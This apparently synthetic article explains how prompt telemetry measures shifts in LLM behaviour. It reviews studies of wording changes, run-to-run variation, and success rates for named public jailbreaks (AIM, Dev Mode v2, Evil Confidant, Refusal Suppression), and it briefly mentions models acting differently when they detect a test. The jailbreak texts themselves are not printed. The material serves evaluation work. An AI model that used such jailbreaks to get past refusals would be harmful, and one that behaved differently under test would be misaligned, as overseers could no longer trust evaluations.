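# Prompt telemetry: measuring how small wording changes and jailbreak attempts shift LLM behaviour

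## What prompt telemetry records and how a shift is measured

Prompt telemetry is the systematic recording of a large language model's inputs, outputs and settings at the time, so that people can count changes in the model's behaviour and trace them to a cause. A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues text. It reads its input, the prompt, and writes an answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. Companies that run assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude keep telemetry to notice faults after an update, and researchers gather it in experiments where they deliberately alter a prompt. In 2024, researchers found that even a greeting or a stray space could change a model's answers on ordinary classification tasks. Telemetry also covers jailbreaks, which are prompts that people write to get output the model's safety training is meant to prevent.

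A model's answers also change when nobody has altered anything, so much of the work of measuring a shift goes into separating changes caused by the prompt from those that would have happened anyway.

### What the model receives and why its answers vary

The text a user types is only part of the prompt. The prompt usually begins with a system prompt, in which the assistant's operator gives instructions about tone, tools and off-limits subjects. Users normally don't see it. The earlier turns of the conversation follow, including the assistant's own answers, and the new message comes last. The model processes all of this as one sequence. Two people who type the same question may therefore send quite different prompts, and repeating a question within a conversation always produces a different prompt, because the second one includes the first exchange.

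The same prompt can produce different answers. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software then picks one in what *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes as a weighted random choice. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most probable token, and higher values give less probable tokens a better chance.

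In practice, answers still vary at temperature 0. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces most of the remaining variation to the load on the server. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 gives 0, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) gives 0.1. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch affects how the chip splits up its sums, so other people's requests alter the last digits of the probabilities computed for yours. Usually this makes no difference, but when two tokens are nearly tied, it can change which one is picked, and the rest of the answer then builds on that token. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the effect across several chips and models and found it negligible for token probabilities near 0 or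 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8.

The amount of variation depends heavily on the model. *The Great Pretender* (2026) sent each of its prompts ten times at temperature 0 and compared the outputs character by character. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave exact matches 98.5% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only 58.5%. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, ran prompts twenty or thirty times each on GPT-4o mini, also at temperature 0, and divided the number of distinct outputs by the number of runs. The ratio was 0.24 for exact repeats and 0.57 for prompts varied with synonyms and light rephrasing. Both studies compare the wording of outputs, so they count harmless rephrasings as differences.

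Overall scores can hold steady while individual outputs change. GPT-5 doesn't let users set the temperature, so *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) ran the same task on it three times. The success rate stayed close to 96%, but the number of valid test cases changed from run to run for 10 of the 43 requirements.

### The fields of a useful record

A record is worth storing when it lets an investigator rule out explanations. If answers grew longer on a Thursday, for example, the investigator needs to know whether the model or system prompt changed that day, or whether many users just asked longer questions. The table lists the fields needed to investigate such a change and compares them with the vocabulary of OpenTelemetry, an open project that standardises how software reports on its own operation.

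| Field | What it helps to explain | Standard OpenTelemetry field? |
|---|---|---|
| Time of the call | Changes that start on a particular day | Yes |
| Model version | A new model behind an unchanged name | Yes, both the requested and the responding model |
| System-prompt version | Edits to the operator's instructions | No, though the full text is an optional field |
| Temperature, seed and similar settings | Random variation | Yes |
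| Prompt length in tokens | Effects of long inputs | Yes |
| Safety-classifier flag (a separate model's warning about dangerous content) | Changes in what users ask, or in the filter | No |
| Refusal | Over-cautious or over-compliant behaviour | No, though a grader's label can carry it |
| Output length in tokens | Wordier or terser answers | Yes |
| User feedback | Changes that users notice | No |

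OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines a standard span, or record of one operation, for each call to a model. It requires the span to name the operation and the provider, and recommends including the temperature, token counts, the name of the responding model and the reason the output stopped. By default, the span omits the system prompt, messages and answers because they are bulky and likely to contain personal data, but operators can opt in to recording them or store the text separately with its own access controls. Operators can therefore use the default record to see that answers became longer or came from a different model, but not to see which wording triggered a behaviour.

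Operators have to add their own way of recording refusals and safety flags. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* attribute list has a prompt name and an agent version, but no prompt version and no field for any of the "No" rows in the table. The nearest thing to a refusal field is an event in OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* that attaches an evaluator's score, label and explanation to an output. The evaluator is often a grader, a model with fixed instructions to label outputs, for instance as refusals or false claims. These conventions are not settled, and according to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), the project moved its generative-AI vocabulary to its own repository in June 2026, where on 21 August it still had the status "Development" and no official release.

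Outsiders who query a commercial service can fill in only part of such a record. *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (2026) carefully documents 200 calls to each of several services, all made between 09:05 and 09:08 UTC on 1 September 2026, and gives the requested and returned model names for each. It lists the default sampling settings as unknown because the providers do not disclose them. Mistral's service returned the same label used in the request, "mistral-large-latest", which can point to different versions over time and so doesn't identify the one that responded.

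### Test prompts, real traffic and replay

Sending fixed test prompts comes closest to a laboratory experiment. The investigator changes one thing (a phrase, the system prompt, the model version), holds the rest constant and compares the answers. With enough repeats, this can establish that the change caused the difference, though it may still be unclear which part of the change did so. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compared to What?* that every edit that alters a prompt's meaning also alters its words, and the model may be reacting to the words.

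However, test prompts are poor evidence of how often a model fails in real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that developers tend to choose such prompts because they are difficult or likely to provoke a failure. A model that fails on 30% of them could have almost any failure rate among users. Models also sometimes infer that they are being tested and behave differently.

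Counting in real traffic measures frequency directly, at least for the conversations an operator may look at. The counts by Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, cover ChatGPT users who allow their data to be used for improving models, and exclude temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files. Such counts are weaker evidence of what caused a shift, because people may start asking a new model for different things, and the operator may edit the system prompt in the same weeks. Williams and colleagues note that such edits confound their own comparison of misbehaviour rates over time. Assigning users at random to the old or the new version would deal with this problem.

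Replay sits between the two. It takes a recorded conversation, removes the last answer and has another model write a new one. Both models get the same context, so differences in users' requests don't affect the comparison. If the conversations are a random sample of traffic, the share of bad answers also estimates how often they would occur in use. OpenAI's forecasts by this method generally came within a factor of two to five of the rates it later measured. But replay stops after one answer, because the user's next message in the recording responds to the old one. It therefore can't show how the conversation would have developed. Replay is also harder to use for answers that depend on tools, because the files or search results available to the original model may be gone.

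Outside researchers rarely have an operator's logs to replay. One substitute is WildChat, a public set of about a million ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Users received free access in return for their conversations and explicitly consented to the release of the de-identified transcripts. The set is ageing, and its conversations are short. In the WildChat sample used in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), about 67% of conversations had two user turns or fewer.

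### The measures

Five measures recur in this field:

- Flip rate = items whose answer changes when the prompt or the model version changes ÷ items tested
- Repeat-run baseline = items whose answer changes when the identical prompt goes twice to the identical model ÷ items tested
- Spread = best score across wordings of a task − worst score across those wordings
- Refusal rate = prompts that the model declines to answer ÷ prompts sent
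- Attack success rate = jailbreak attempts that obtain the forbidden output ÷ jailbreak attempts

Drift is a change over time in how a service answers the same prompts. Investigators express it as a flip rate or a difference in score between two dates, rather than with a formula of its own.

Spread tends to widen as an investigator tries more wordings, even if the scores differ only by chance, so it means little unless the number of wordings is also reported. Refusal rate and attack success rate need not add up to 100%, because a model may respond to a jailbreak attempt with harmless generalities, which is neither a refusal nor a successful attack. Both rates usually depend on a grader's judgement, so changing the grader can make a model's behaviour appear to shift when it hasn't.

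A single run per prompt is also weak evidence of refusal. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats every prompt as having its own probability of refusal, estimated from repeated runs. If all probabilities are assumed equally likely at the start (a uniform prior), r refusals in n runs give that probability a Beta(1 + r, 1 + n − r) distribution. At 95% confidence, the true refusal probability could then be as low as 22% after one refusal in one run, and as low as 76% after ten in ten. When Kher and colleagues sent 100 harmful prompts to GPT-4o mini, nearly all showed the same refusal behaviour, but the model seldom refused a few of them. An average would hide those few, so the method can also report the lowest probability in the set, or the number of prompts above a chosen threshold.

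### Setting a flip rate against its baseline

Suppose an operator adds one sentence to a system prompt and wants to know whether it changes the model's answers. The numbers here are invented. The operator sends 1,000 multiple-choice questions with the old system prompt and again with the new one, and 120 answers change, which is a flip rate of 12%. The operator then sends the questions twice with the old system prompt, and 90 answers change. This repeat-run baseline of 9% leaves 3 percentage points attributable to the new sentence.

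If we treat the two counts as independent, the 95% interval around that difference runs from about 0.3 to 5.7 points, so there is probably an effect, but it may be tiny. With 200 questions and the same percentages, the interval would run from −3 to +9 points, and the operator would learn very little about the effect.

The direction of each change also matters, because changes in opposite directions offset each other in the accuracy score. If 55 of the 120 changed answers went from right to wrong, 40 from wrong to right, and 25 from one wrong option to another, accuracy would fall by only 1.5 points even though 12% of the answers differed. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) introduced a count of "flips" for this reason, in a study of compressed models whose accuracy showed too little of the change. The count excludes moves between wrong answers, which would have raised its figures by a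 further 20 to 40%.

The baseline can account for an entire apparent effect. When Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9% of them. Paraphrasing a single sentence without changing the gender altered 14.1% of the answers, a statistically indistinguishable rate, so the 14.9% figure alone is not evidence of gender bias. A paraphrase is a stricter comparison than an exact repeat because it also accounts for the model's sensitivity to wording in general. The same procedure still found a clear gender bias on a task of guessing people's occupations from short biographies.

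Conversations may need yet another comparison. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) examines what happens when a user disputes a model's answer. Its control replays the same exchange and asks for the answer again, omitting only the user's objection. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its answer in up to 26% of cases under that control, and a raw flip rate would have counted all of those changes as effects of the objection. Huang and Zhang also warn that a single flip rate combines cases where a model corrects a mistake under pressure with cases where it abandons a right answer.

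Subtraction is still an imperfect correction. Suppose the model answers "yes" to a yes/no question with probability p under the old wording and q under the new one. Two runs of the old wording disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and an old and a new run disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Subtracting the first from the second gives (q − p)(1 − 2p), which is zero when p is 0.5, whatever q is. The corrected flip rate therefore shows no effect even if the new wording moves the model from an even split to almost always answering "yes". With p at 0.6 and q at 0.9, the flip rate is 42% against a baseline of 48%, so the corrected rate is negative even though the new wording made "yes" much more likely. It is better to run each wording many times and compare p with q, or to read the model's probabilities where the provider exposes them. Yang and colleagues found that measures using the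 probabilities detected effects far better than flip rate, which also misses a fall in "yes" from 95% to 85% because "yes" remains the likelier answer.

### How many conversations a rare behaviour takes

The behaviours that worry operators most may turn up once in tens of thousands of conversations. If a behaviour has a true rate p, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent conversations is 1 − (1 − p)^n, so a 95% chance takes about 3/p conversations. Sheahan and Carroll sampled about 100,000 WildChat conversations, which gives a 95% chance of catching a behaviour with a true rate of 0.003%, or three in 100,000. A test of 1,000 randomly drawn conversations would catch the same behaviour about 3% of the time, so a clean result is almost no evidence that the behaviour is absent.

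Catching a behaviour once is much easier than measuring how often it occurs. One event in 100,000 conversations is an observed rate of 0.001%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.00003% to 0.0056%. Comparing two versions is harder still. An operator needs nearly 800,000 conversations from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that a rate has doubled from 0.003% to 0.006%, at the usual 5% significance level.

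The grader's errors also make rare cases hard to find. Suppose, for illustration, that it wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand, which would not be a bad error rate. In 100,000 conversations with three real cases, it would raise about 100 false alarms, and someone would have to read every flagged answer to find the three.

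## Greetings, spaces and jailbreaks added to 11 classification tasks

Ordinary answers change far more often than rare failures occur, so a few thousand questions are enough to count the changes. *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (Salinas and Morstatter, 2024) compared 23 versions of the same prompts, some differing by a single space. The experiment ran between 1 December 2023 and 3 January 2024 on gpt-3.5-turbo-1106, a version of the model behind ChatGPT at the time.

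The two researchers, both at the University of Southern California, were interested in data labelling. Social scientists and computer scientists had begun using LLMs to decide, thousands of items at a time, whether a comment was toxic or a tweet sarcastic. They have to ask for answers in a format that software can read, and those who label sensitive material such as hate speech sometimes add a jailbreak so that the model doesn't refuse. In *To “Howdy,” or Not to “Howdy,” That Is the Question* (Cohen, 2024), an article on the university's news site, Salinas said that people made these choices about the prompt while wondering what effect they had.

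### The tasks and the changes

The experiment used 11 tasks with 1,000 items each, so every version of the prompt produced 11,000 answers. In ten of the tasks, the model picks from a fixed set of labels. For example, it judges whether a statement about a passage is true, whether a sentence is grammatical, whether a short text is funny, or whether a film review is positive. The eleventh task consists of maths word problems with numerical answers, and it is the only one whose prompt includes an instruction to write out the reasoning before the answer.

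Some versions changed only the output format. They asked for a Python list (a bracketed list, as in the programming language) or for JSON, XML, CSV or YAML, which are common layouts for data, or they named no format at all. All other versions asked for a Python list and added one thing to it:

- a space at the start or the end
- "Hello.", "Hello!" or "Howdy!" at the start, or "Thank you." at the end
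- a command in place of the question
- a promise to tip $1, $10, $100 or $1,000, or a remark that there would be no tip
- one of four public jailbreaks, three of them from the top of a website that ranked jailbreaks by popularity and score

Salinas and Morstatter set the temperature to 0 and used software to extract the answers. They counted refusals and unreadable answers as invalid. The totals in the table are the sums of their counts for each task, and each row compares one version of the prompt with the plain Python-list prompt.

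| Change to the prompt | Answers changed (of 11,000) | Flip rate | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | – | – | 79% |
| Space at the end | 508 | 4.6% | 78% |
| Space at the start | 570 | 5.2% | 78% |
| "Thank you." at the end | 618 | 5.6% | 78% |
| Remark that there will be no tip | 704 | 6.4% | 78% |
| Greeting (three versions) | 744–760 | 6.8–6.9% | 78% |
| Promise of a tip (four amounts) | 800–844 | 7.3–7.7% | 78% |
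| Command instead of question | 940 | 8.5% | 78% |
| Jailbreak: Refusal Suppression | 2,640 | 24.0% | 67% |
| Jailbreak: Evil Confidant | 3,496 | 31.8% | 60% |
| Jailbreak: AIM | 10,237 | 93.1% | 6% |
| Jailbreak: Dev Mode v2 | 10,533 | 95.8% | 4% |

Salinas and Morstatter also mapped the prompt versions, placing those with similar patterns of right, wrong and invalid answers close together. "Thank you." landed far from the main cluster, and they remark on how much more it changed than a greeting did. But the thanks changed 618 answers, while each greeting changed at least 744. The counts are the better guide, because reducing 11,000 answers to a few dimensions distorts distances.

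### Output formats

Specifying an output format changed more answers than any of the small additions. Compared with a prompt that specified no format, asking for a Python list changed 13.5% of answers, JSON 14.3%, YAML 17.3%, XML 20.7% and CSV 23.5%. The paper's summary figure of at least 10% is therefore somewhat conservative. Some of these changes may come from the extraction software, because it is harder to extract an answer from a paragraph than from a list.

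Accuracy was highest with no format (80%), followed by the Python list and JSON (79%), YAML (77%), XML (74%) and CSV (73%). No single option was best on every task. CSV cut accuracy on the true-or-false questions from 86% to 39%, but it scored highest of any version on film reviews (94%).

Outside the jailbreaks, the largest effect on a single task came from an OpenAI setting, separate from the prompt, that forces the output to be valid JSON. When Salinas and Morstatter switched it on without changing the wording of the JSON prompt, accuracy on the maths problems fell from 80% to 20%. Accuracy on each of the other ten tasks changed by no more than one percentage point, so the maths problems account for almost all of the fall in overall accuracy from 79% to 73%.

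The paper doesn't explain the drop. A plausible cause is that the maths prompt asks for reasoning first, but a model that has to produce a JSON object may skip to the answer. An investigator who had stored only the prompts would see two identical texts with very different results.

### Jailbreaks around harmless questions

With AIM and Dev Mode v2, about 90% of responses were invalid, mostly a stock refusal, even to harmless questions such as whether someone had liked a film. Salinas and Morstatter suspect that OpenAI had trained the model specifically not to respond to these two jailbreaks, which were the most popular on the website.

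An expanded version of the paper has results that fit this explanation. It adds three sizes of Llama, an openly available model from Meta. The largest, Llama 70B, scored 65% without a jailbreak, 55% with AIM and 45% with Dev Mode v2, while the OpenAI model scored only 6% and 4% with the same two jailbreaks. The near-total failure was therefore due to the OpenAI model rather than the jailbreaks themselves, and even one company's service may respond differently to the same jailbreak from one version to the next.

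The result also makes the refusal rate harder to interpret. A rate of 90% would normally suggest a model that is strict about harmful requests, but here the requests were harmless and the model refused because of the text around them. The experiment has no attack success rate because nobody asked for forbidden output.

Refusal Suppression and Evil Confidant led to refusals less than 3% of the time. People labelling sensitive data want few refusals, but both jailbreaks also made the labels less accurate. Salinas and Morstatter had expected this from Evil Confidant but were surprised to see it with Refusal Suppression, which lowered accuracy by about 12 points. Much of that loss is again in maths, where accuracy fell from 80% to 27%. The average loss over the other ten tasks is a little under 8 points.

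For a researcher who wants usable labels, the errors' bias toward one label may be a bigger problem than their number. In further tests without a specified format, Evil Confidant led the model to label more than 99% of comments as toxic and every sentence in the grammar task as unacceptable.

### How hundreds of flips leave accuracy unchanged

Every small addition in the table changed at least 500 answers, but the gains and losses largely cancelled out, so none moved overall accuracy by more than about a point.

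On tasks with two labels, we can estimate how many flips were losses (right to wrong) and how many were gains (wrong to right), since every flip is one or the other if we leave aside invalid answers. If L is the number of losses and G is the number of gains, then L + G is the number of flips and L − G is the fall in the number of right answers. Starting the prompt with "Hello." changed 66 of the 1,000 true-or-false answers, and accuracy stayed at 78%, so there were about 33 losses and 33 gains. The published accuracies are whole percentages, so each of these estimates could be off by about five.

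The near-even split between gains and losses is a little surprising, because the model got 79% of answers right to begin with and so had many more right answers to lose than wrong ones to fix. If a space at the end had flipped right and wrong answers in proportion to their numbers on each task, about three-quarters of the 508 flips would have been losses, and overall accuracy would have fallen by more than 2 points. The average of the task scores fell by about half a point. This is probably because flips concentrate on items where the model was close to undecided. Its original answers on those items are little better than chance, so changing them is about as likely to help as to hurt.

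But gains and losses within a task don't always cancel out so fully, and the average over 11 tasks sometimes hides a clear shift in one of them. The promise of a $10 tip changed 111 answers on sarcasm and lowered accuracy there from 63% to 56%, which implies about 90 losses and 20 gains. The other three tip amounts had almost the same effect. Salinas and Morstatter conclude that tips made little difference to performance, which is true of the overall score but not of labelling sarcastic tweets. Turning the question into a command lowered accuracy by 7 points on humour and 4 on toxicity, and raised it by 2 points each on grammar, maths and the true-or-false questions.

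The most extreme case was adding "Thank you." to the end of Llama 70B's prompts, which raised its accuracy on humour from 42% to 59% but lowered it on sarcasm from 71% to 62% and on grammar from 68% to 60%. On the sarcasm task, 506 of the 1,000 answers changed. Overall accuracy fell from 65% to 64%.

Chance variation between runs could produce some of this cancelling, since random changes in answers also go in both directions. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, dealt with this in newer models by collecting 20 answers to each benchmark question with about 10,000 tokens of made-up words before it and 20 without. For question i, let Δᵢ be the share of correct answers with the made-up words minus the share without. The mean of Δᵢ over all questions is the ordinary change in accuracy. The mean of |Δᵢ|, which they call instability, ignores the sign, so gains and losses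 add up rather than cancel.

Taking absolute values makes random variation look like instability. To correct for this, Zhang and colleagues simulated experiments in which both groups of answers came from the runs without made-up words, measured the instability that still appeared, and subtracted it. On MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test across many subjects, GPT-4.1's accuracy changed by 0.0 points, but its corrected instability was 4.3 points. Accuracy on the worst-affected tenth of questions fell by an average of 19.7 points. GPT-5.5 was steadier, with a change of 0.3 points, an instability of 2.4 points and an average loss of 10.0 points in the worst tenth. Gains on some questions therefore still offset losses on others after properly correcting for chance, at least when the added text is this long.

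### Human disagreement as a predictor

If flips fall on borderline items, they might fall on the items that people find hard to classify. Salinas and Morstatter tested this on the toxicity task, where at least 100 people had labelled each comment. For each comment, they computed the Shannon entropy of the human labels, which is zero when everyone agrees and highest when people split evenly between toxic and non-toxic. They then correlated this with the entropy of the model's answers across versions of the prompt.

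The correlation was 0.12 for both small additions and tips, −0.07 for output formats and −0.38 for jailbreaks. The two positive correlations are in the expected direction but very weak, since they each account for only about 1.5% of the variation.

The negative figure for jailbreaks means that the model's answers varied more on comments that people agreed about. The paper's explanation is muddled because it calls the items with the lowest entropy the most confusing, when people disagreed least about them. A jailbreak that makes the model label nearly everything toxic could produce this pattern by overturning its answers on plainly harmless comments. In any case, human disagreement is a poor predictor of which labels a greeting will change.

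The model's own uncertainty seems to be a slightly better predictor. Zhang and colleagues had three other models flag ambiguous questions, and found no relation between these flags and the size or direction of the change. Uncertainty in the tested model's answers without the added text predicted the size of the change, with a modest rank correlation of 0.21 once they measured the two in separate runs. It didn't predict whether the change would help or hurt. This fits the idea of near-ties, but it also suggests that a team has to run the model several times to find the fragile items, because it can't find them by reading through the dataset.

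### One model, and no repeat run

The January 2024 paper covers only one model, and its figures do not transfer well to others. Starting the prompt with "Hello." changed 43% of answers from Llama 7B, 21% from Llama 13B and 13% from Llama 70B, compared with 7% from the OpenAI model. Promising larger tips did not change the OpenAI model's overall score, but Llama 70B's score fell steadily from 62% at $1 to 57% at $1,000.

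The lack of a repeat-run baseline is a more serious problem. Salinas and Morstatter set the temperature to 0 to make the outputs deterministic, but they don't report sending the same prompt twice. Answers still vary at that setting, so some of their flips would have happened even if the prompt had stayed the same.

Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, give an idea of how many answers change when the same prompt is repeated. They sent the same questions ten times to GPT-3.5 Turbo at temperature 0 with a fixed seed. Without worked examples in the prompt, all ten answers agreed on 82–96% of items in seven tasks, but on only 46% in college maths. Two runs disagree less often than ten do. If one answer in ten differs, 9 of the 45 pairs of runs disagree, and if the answers split five to five, 25 do. Assuming each unstable item switches between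 only two answers, the repeat-run baseline would be between about 1% and 10% for the seven tasks and between 11% and 30% for college maths. This is only a rough guide because the tasks differ from those of Salinas and Morstatter, but a 5% flip rate from an added space is well within the 1–10% range.

This concern also applies to newer models. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) compared how often models changed their answers when a multiple-choice question's options were reordered and when the same question was repeated unchanged. The closed models it tested, which outsiders can use only through a company's service, changed their answers about as often in both cases. Only gpt-6-luna showed a clear extra effect from the order.

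The task-level counts in the Salinas and Morstatter study allow a partial check on whether wording caused the changed answers. On maths, every small addition and every tip changed between 165 and 205 of the 1,000 answers. A space at the end changed 176 and a reworded instruction changed 185. If wording were the cause, a larger edit should change noticeably more answers than a smaller one. The counts are similar, so most of the changes are probably due to chance, made more likely by the long written reasoning. Maths accounts for about a third of all the answers changed by an added space.

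On the other ten tasks, by contrast, a space at the end changed 3.3% of answers, greetings 5.6–5.7%, and the command 7.6%. Chance alone would give roughly the same figure for each, so the gap of about 4 points between the space and the command is good evidence that wording matters. The sarcasm result under the four tips is also good evidence, since reruns alone would not be expected to lower it by 6 or 7 points every time. The claim about a single space is the least secure, because the data can't distinguish its effect from chance. Sending the baseline prompts a second time would have mostly settled this, with about 4% more calls.

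## ChatGPT compared with itself, March and June 2023

An earlier study, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), did send some of its prompts twice. It used the same prompts to compare the March 2023 and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT. Its most quoted result turned out to depend heavily on the choice of test questions, although the paper had seemed to support the many users who were complaining that summer that GPT-4 had got worse.

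### Two versions, eight tasks

Chen and colleagues queried the models through OpenAI's API, which lets other programs call a model, rather than through the ChatGPT website. They left the system prompt at its default and set the temperature to 0.1. For each task they recorded a score, the length of the output in characters, and the flip rate between the two versions' final answers, which they called "mismatch".

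OpenAI had announced the June versions. OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) explains that developers could either name a dated version or ask for plain "gpt-4", which pointed to the newest one. OpenAI scheduled the switch for 27 June, when programs that used the plain name would start getting a different model without any edit to their code.

The scores here come from the revised paper of October 2023, which has eight tasks where the first version had four.

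| Task (number of questions) | Measure | GPT-4, March → June | GPT-3.5, March → June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this number prime? (1,000) | Correct | 84.0% → 51.1% | 49.6% → 76.2% |
| Counting "happy" numbers (500) | Correct | 83.6% → 35.2% | 30.6% → 48.2% |
| Sensitive questions (100) | Answered directly | 21.0% → 5.0% | 2.0% → 8.0% |
| Opinion survey (1,506) | Answered | 97.6% → 23.4% | 94.3% → 96.7% |
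| Questions needing several look-ups (7,405) | Exact match | 1.2% → 37.8% | 22.8% → 14.0% |
| Easy programming problems (50) | Directly executable | 52.0% → 10.0% | 22.0% → 2.0% |
| US medical exam (340) | Correct | 86.6% → 82.1% | 54.3% → 54.7% |
| Visual puzzles given as text (467) | Exact match | 24.6% → 27.2% | 10.9% → 14.3% |

The two models often moved in opposite directions, so the table doesn't support a general claim that ChatGPT was getting worse. GPT-4's largest gain, on questions needing several look-ups, is weak evidence that its knowledge improved. The software around the model required replies in a particular layout and discarded those from the March version that didn't follow it, which happened often, in at least one case after the model had found the right answer.

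### Sensitive questions and a public jailbreak

The models were not supposed to directly answer any of the 100 sensitive questions, such as how to make money by breaking the law. Chen and colleagues labelled every response by hand, which avoids relying on a grader whose own behaviour might change. GPT-4 answered 21 questions in March and 5 in June. If we treat the two sets of responses as independent, the 95% interval for that 16-point fall is about 7 to 25 points, so the shift is probably real. GPT-3.5 went from two answers to eight, which could easily be chance, and the paper's remark that it became "less conservative" is based on those six more answers.

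GPT-4's refusals also got shorter. In March it typically wrote a paragraph explaining why it would not help, and in June it typically wrote a one-sentence apology. The average output length fell from more than 600 characters to about 140.

Chen and colleagues then sent the same questions inside AIM, one of the public jailbreaks that Salinas and Morstatter later used. GPT-4 answered 78% of them in March and 31% in June, while GPT-3.5 answered 100% in March and 96% in June. GPT-4 had become harder to jailbreak this way, though its 31% in June was still well above the 5% it answered directly without AIM. GPT-3.5 had barely changed, but the later version that Salinas and Morstatter tested refused most requests sent inside AIM.

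### Code that ran once the formatting was gone

The programming test used 50 problems from the "easy" category of LeetCode, a practice site that runs submitted code against its own tests. The prompt asked for code only, and the researchers submitted each reply unedited. GPT-4 solved 26 problems in March and 5 in June.

The June version of GPT-4 usually put its code between lines of triple quotation marks, which make a chat window display it neatly but aren't valid Python. After Chen and colleagues removed the text around the code, June GPT-4 passed 35 of the 50 problems and March GPT-4 still passed 26. GPT-4's score therefore fell from 52% to 10% with the surrounding text included and rose from 52% to 70% with it removed. The fall is too large to be chance, but the rise is less certain because it amounts to nine problems. With the surrounding text removed, GPT-3.5 barely changed, going from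 46% in March to 48% in June.

Each count is useful for a different purpose. A company that fed the model's output straight into another program would have seen failures in June, while someone copying code from a chat window would have noticed no change or a slight improvement.

Chen and colleagues suggest that a decline in following instructions explains many of GPT-4's shifts. Their most dramatic figure has the same weakness as the code score. When they asked for "yes or no" in square brackets, compliance fell from 99.5% to 0.5%, but the June version used the brackets and only capitalised the word inside. In a more convincing test, they told GPT-4 not to say "sorry" or "as an AI model" when answering the sensitive questions, and it complied 74% of the time in March and 19% in June.

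### Changed opinions against a repeat-run baseline

GPT-3.5 answered almost every question of the opinion survey in both months, and its response rate rose by only about two points. Chen and colleagues found a larger change when they compared the answers themselves, 27% of which differed between March and June. They also ran each version twice on the same questions. The two March runs disagreed on 2.8% of answers and the two June runs on 7.0%. Variation between runs can't explain 20 points of the change, even at the higher June rate, which makes this the best-supported shift in the paper.

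The medical exam results show a similar pattern, but the evidence is weaker. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose by 0.4 points while 27.9% of its answers changed, and GPT-4's fell by 4.5 points while 12.2% changed. The paper doesn't report how many exam answers change when the same model version is run again. The survey's repeat-run baseline is a poor substitute because the exam prompt asked for written reasoning, which makes chance changes more likely.

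### The prime-number dispute

The prime-number result drew the most attention. The first version of the paper, from July 2023, tested the model on 500 numbers between 1,000 and 20,000, using a prompt that included an instruction to think step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that all 500 numbers in the original test were prime. A model that always answers "prime" would therefore score 100% and one that always answers "composite" would score 0%, though neither can tell the two apart. They ran their own test on 500 composite numbers, which March GPT-4 almost always labelled prime and June GPT-4 almost always labelled composite. They concluded that all four models were equally bad at the task and that only the default guess had changed between versions.

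They drew a broader distinction between capability and behaviour. A model acquires its capabilities in pre-training, which takes months and is too expensive to repeat. Fine-tuning, which is cheaper and which developers repeat regularly, then shapes how the model responds. A model can therefore stop displaying an ability in response to a given prompt without having lost it.

Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers, which gave the figures of 84.0% and 51.1%. The revised paper also breaks the answers down by type:

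| GPT-4 version | Primes identified correctly | Composites identified correctly | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 97.6% | 70.4% | 84.0% |
| June 2023 | 2.4% | 99.8% | 51.1% |

The June row is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's account. That version labelled 98.7% of all numbers composite (the paper reports 99.7%, but its figures add up to 98.7%), so it was hardly testing for primality. The March row seems to contradict their account, because a model that nearly always guesses "prime" can't identify 70% of composites.

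The two teams had used very different composites, however. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from all composites in the range, while Narayanan and Kapoor kept only products of two primes that were both above 30. Only 906 of the 16,907 composites between 1,000 and 20,000, or about 5%, fit that description. Of all the composites, 67% are even or end in 5. Someone who called those numbers composite and every other number prime would get all the primes and about 67% of the composites right, for an overall score of about 84%, about the same as March GPT-4's 84.0%.

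This match doesn't prove that the March version used only the last digit, but its score is no evidence that it could do more. Some of its written steps were right and others were wrong. It correctly noted that 9175 is divisible by 5, but wrote that dividing 4323 by 3 gives 1441 "with a remainder", when the division is exact. It often listed the possible divisors and declared that none worked without doing the divisions, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor said it was pretending to run the algorithm.

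The other maths task is better evidence that the written steps could matter. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1. For example, 13 is happy because 1² + 3² = 10 and 1² + 0² = 1. GPT-4 had to count the happy numbers in a short interval. Without an instruction to think step by step, Chen and colleagues measured 27.0% accuracy for the March version and 32.0% for the June version. With the instruction, accuracy rose to 83.6% for March but only 35.2% for June. The June version had largely stopped writing out steps, and its average answer was 10 characters long, down from about 2,160 in March.

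On the whole, the revised data support the view that behaviour changed. When neither version was asked for steps, June GPT-4 did no worse than March GPT-4 on happy numbers, but it no longer benefited from being asked for them. To find out whether it could still do the work, someone would need a prompt that got the June version to write out its steps, and would then compare the scores. In a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor said that slightly different prompts were needed to elicit the capability. They had acknowledged in July that a hidden capability was little comfort to a developer whose prompt had stopped working.

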